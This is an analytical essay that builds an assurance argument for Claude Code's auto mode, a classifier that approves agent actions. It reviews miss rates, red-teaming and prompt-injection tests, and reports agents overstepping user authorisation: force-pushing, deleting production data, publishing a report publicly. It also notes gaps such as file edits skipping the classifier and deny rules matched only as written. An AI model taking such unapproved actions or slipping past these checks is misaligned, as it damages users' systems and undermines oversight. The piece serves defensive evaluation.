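Claude Code's auto mode lets a classifier approve the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic launched it in March 2026 and made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August. Anthropic has also published several tests of how often auto mode fails, which provide enough real numbers to build an assurance argument.

### The system and the claim

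Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands, unless auto mode is on. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its project folder without approval, and nearly every other action goes to the classifier, a language model. The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action before deciding.

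Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the classifier, because they might lead it to a bad decision. It also withholds tool results, where an attacker could plant instructions. A separate probe scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

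In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic set out to learn whether its classifier was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts", and reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure. The claim is relative to an average user, so it can be true alongside Anthropic's earlier statement, in March, that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

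Anthropic's staff have sometimes claimed more than the company has published. Willison (2026) quotes Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, telling a conference audience in July that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". No set of tests could support that, so an assurance argument should use the published claim.

### The March tests

Anthropic's first results came from three sets of actions. The intervals below assume that the actions in each set are independent.

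| Actions tested | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval for both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% | 8% to 30% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |
| 10,000 ordinary actions from staff sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |

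The second stage makes auto mode usable, because it cuts the false alarms in 10,000 actions from about 850 to 40. It also more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through.

The 17% that Anthropic calls "the honest number" is imprecise. The nearest whole count is 9 out of 52, which gives the wide interval in the table. (No whole number out of 52 gives 6.6%, so some of these figures may be averages over several runs.) Anthropic explains that the set is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to capture it.

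The 52 actions also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic used the same kind of test set to tune the first stage and to decide what information the classifier should get. Tuning on a test set usually makes the score higher than it would be on new cases.

The explanation for the misses is more useful to an author than the miss rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every change made it worse overall. An author should therefore expect more misses when requests are vague.

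### Testers and the classifier on the same commands

For the August study, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

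Anthropic also published how often only one of the two caught the command. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers missed 86.4% of the commands and the classifier missed 11.0%, a ratio of nearly eight to one. This eases the worry that a faster agent could do more harm in total, because auto mode would let more dangerous commands through only if the agent attempted about eight times as many. Such a rise seems unlikely, since Anthropic reports that business users on auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. However, pull requests are only a rough guide to how many dangerous commands an agent attempts.

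Putting a person behind the classifier would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands (5%) that the classifier missed. Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured, and they weren't working on their own code. Developers might check a command more carefully if it could delete a week of their own work. But they would have to be more than six times as good as the testers to match the classifier, so this objection probably doesn't overturn the result.

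A more serious problem is that the commands were "clearly dangerous", whereas the March misses mostly involved doubt about permission. Users have an advantage over the classifier in those cases, because someone who typed "clean up the PR" knows whether they meant a force-push. The testers couldn't use that knowledge, because somebody else had inserted the commands. Anthropic has published no comparison of users and the classifier on vague requests.

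The interval around the classifier's 11% would be 9% to 13% if the 1,053 commands were independent. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands there were. If the vendor had rotated nine commands and the classifier always missed one, the result would also have been about 11%, but it would describe only nine cases.

A block may not be final either, because the decision returns to the user after repeated blocks. If one in ten blocked commands reached users, and they approved 86% of those, the miss rate would rise from 11% to about 19%. Users may pay more attention to a command that the classifier has just blocked, but nobody has published a measurement of this.

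### Artificial attacks and real sessions

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

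Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This total includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the result for the unseen attacks matters more. If the old version missed 12% of those too, the new version's miss rate on them was about

$$0.12 \times 0.5 + 0.88 \times 0.02 \approx 7.8\%$$

The improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks of the same kind. The published accounts don't give the number of attacks, so an outsider can't calculate an interval. Anthropic also warns readers not to treat 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists defining user authorisation among the problems that developers of such monitors still have to solve. The same problem was the main cause of the March misses.

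Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data for this purpose. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

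These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose users run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. The published percentages would then mean about six seriously harmful sessions in manual mode and seven in auto mode. The comparison reverses whenever auto mode sessions are more than 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones.

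The kind of work may also differ, because Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, and those who follow this advice will do their riskiest work in manual mode. Nearly half of active command-line users had also created a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, so some of the harm in "manual" sessions may have come from commands that no person reviewed.

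Anthropic also describes three incidents from inside the company. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked it. Such cases show that auto mode sometimes prevents real harm, but we can't tell from them how often it fails.

### No successes in 720 injection attempts

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each against three Claude models with auto mode on. All 720 attempts against each model failed.

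If all 720 attempts were independent, the attack success rate would be at most 0.4% with 95% confidence. If the ten attempts in a scenario always have the same outcome, only the 72 scenarios count and the bound is 4.1%. Pooling the three models wouldn't lower the 4.1% bound, because they all faced the same scenarios.

The test also provides little evidence of what auto mode itself contributes, because the models already resisted almost all of these attacks, so the classifier and probe had very few to stop. With permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, which is two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models.

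The evidence that automatic review can help is better, but some of it concerns a competing product. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without automatic review and 5.83% of the time with the review built into OpenAI's coding agent. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but that this result holds only with auto mode on.

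All 720 attempts used attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic presents this as a fair test because every model in the results faced unfamiliar attacks. It is fair for comparing models, but an attacker targeting a particular product will practise on that product. Both coding agents also used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built without the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions.

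According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, a targeted attack outside the tested scenarios later succeeded in most of 15 runs. The researcher paraphrased Anthropic's reply as saying that auto mode relies on "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

Neither the Apollo result nor the injection result includes a comparison with manual review. Of the four August results, only the tester study and the flagged sessions bear directly on the claim that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user, and the flagged sessions are weak evidence.

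### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

In April 2026, an outside team tested auto mode on the kind of request that Anthropic's March results suggested would be hard (Ji, Li and colleagues, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). The team gave the agent 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. Each test environment contained items the user had authorised the agent to change and similar ones it had to leave alone. Some requests were explicit, while others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

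The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode allowed 115 of them. That is 81%, with a 95% interval of 74% to 87% that allows for related actions within a request. The total combines two different failures:

| Route | Unsafe actions | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits, which skip the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Actions that the classifier checked | 91 | 64 | 70% |

The agent made the file edits because it often couldn't find the usual command for a task. To cancel a job, for example, it might edit the file that listed the jobs. Anthropic allows such edits because developers can review and undo them with version control. That works for ordinary code, but some firms control live systems through files in a project folder. At other firms, editing a list of jobs might change nothing, so the 81% would overstate the danger there.

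The classifier also blocked 32% of the harmless actions it checked, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's sample of everyday work. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode on and 38 with all permission checks off, so auto mode barely helped on these tasks.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their tasks to be ambiguous. The 17% comes from 52 selected actions, although they describe it as a rate for production traffic. Neither figure therefore shows what share of dangerous actions auto mode misses in ordinary use. Their study used one model as the agent, ran each request once and used another model to grade the actions. A person who checked 50 of the grades agreed with 44.

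The study is strong evidence that auto mode's miss rate depends on the request. It doesn't refute Anthropic's relative claim, because nobody showed the same actions to human reviewers. People who click through prompts might have missed most of those actions too.

Authors who look for newer independent results should check what the researchers ran. *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026) includes auto mode in a comparison of approval systems, but it used an OpenAI model as the classifier. Its results therefore describe Anthropic's software with a substitute classifier model.

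### Six defeaters

Suppose a software firm wants to use auto mode and has to decide what it can claim. The table records its main doubts.

| Defeater | Evidence affected | Status | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The testers weren't working on their own code, so real users may be more careful | 13.6% against 89% | Accepted | The head of engineering accepts it, because users would have to be over six times as good as the testers |
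| Safety systems selected the sessions, and users chose the mode | 6.3% against 2.4% | Open | Leave this result out of the argument |
| The attacks were optimised against a different model | 0 of 720 | Open | Make no claim about attackers who adapt |
| The tests used a non-standard browser connection | 0 of 720 | Refuted for this firm | Give the agent no browser |
| The product has changed since the tests | All results | Open | Repeat the command test before relying on the comparison |
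| Auto mode misses most unsafe actions when requests are vague, and doesn't check file edits | Any claim about all dangerous actions | Open | Compare only clearly dangerous commands, and limit what the agent can reach |

The product has changed substantially. The injection tests used Claude Code 2.1.205, and Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, describes versions up to 2.1.302. In March the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, and in many sessions Anthropic's servers do the checking instead.

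Some of auto mode's rules have become looser and others stricter. In March, it blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch, but it now allows them by default. A run with no user present used to stop after repeated blocks, but now the agent continues without the blocked action. Anthropic has also added many restrictions, including one on changing jobs in a shared cluster beyond those the user named, which might prevent some of the failures that Ji and colleagues found. Most file edits in the project folder still skip the classifier. The overall miss rate could be higher or lower than it was in the summer.

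Anthropic deserves credit for making most of these objections possible by disclosing how it chose the sessions, which model the attacks targeted, what kind of browser connection the testers used and which versions they ran. It also published the 17% figure, not just the more flattering 5.7%. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommends isolated environments and says that the classifier may still allow risky actions, and the documentation says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". The August announcement states that its data cover only Claude Code, which matters because Anthropic has since extended auto mode to other Claude apps.

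### The finished argument

The firm still has to choose its enforced limits, and some obvious ones are weaker than they look. Telling the agent "don't push" makes the classifier block pushes, but Claude Code can lose that instruction when it shortens a long conversation. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks a command in every mode. But deny rules match commands as written, and the documentation describes a setting in which the agent can run commands in forms the rules don't match. A rule on the code server that rejects the agent's pushes doesn't depend on how the agent words the command.

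The built-in sandbox gives commands no network access by default, but the classifier can approve extra hosts for a particular command, so part of the network limit depends on a control that sometimes fails. A firewall that the agent can't change would close this gap. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

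The firm's argument might read:

> In Anthropic's 2026 study, auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, while paid testers clicking through prompts blocked 13.6%. We expect auto mode to stop more of these commands than our developers do now, and we will repeat the test on our own version before relying on this. We do not claim that it does better than a careful reviewer, or that it does better on vague requests. We also do not claim that auto mode is safe or secure. It missed the other 11% of clearly dangerous commands, 17% of real overeager actions (95% interval 8% to 30%), and most unsafe actions in an independent test of ambiguous requests. Attackers failed in all 72 tested scenarios, but we do not know how often an attacker who adapts would succeed. We therefore limit what the agent can reach. It works in a sandbox with no browser, customer data or production passwords, and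 a firewall allows connections only to hosts on our list. The code server rejects its pushes to the main branch, and files that control live systems are outside its folder. If we have set these limits correctly and the agent has no other route, it cannot directly change production or read customer data. It could still destroy or leak the code in its sandbox, so we keep backups that it cannot reach. A person reviews every change before release, but may miss something. This argument expires on 5 January 2027, or sooner if the model, classifier, rules or tools change.
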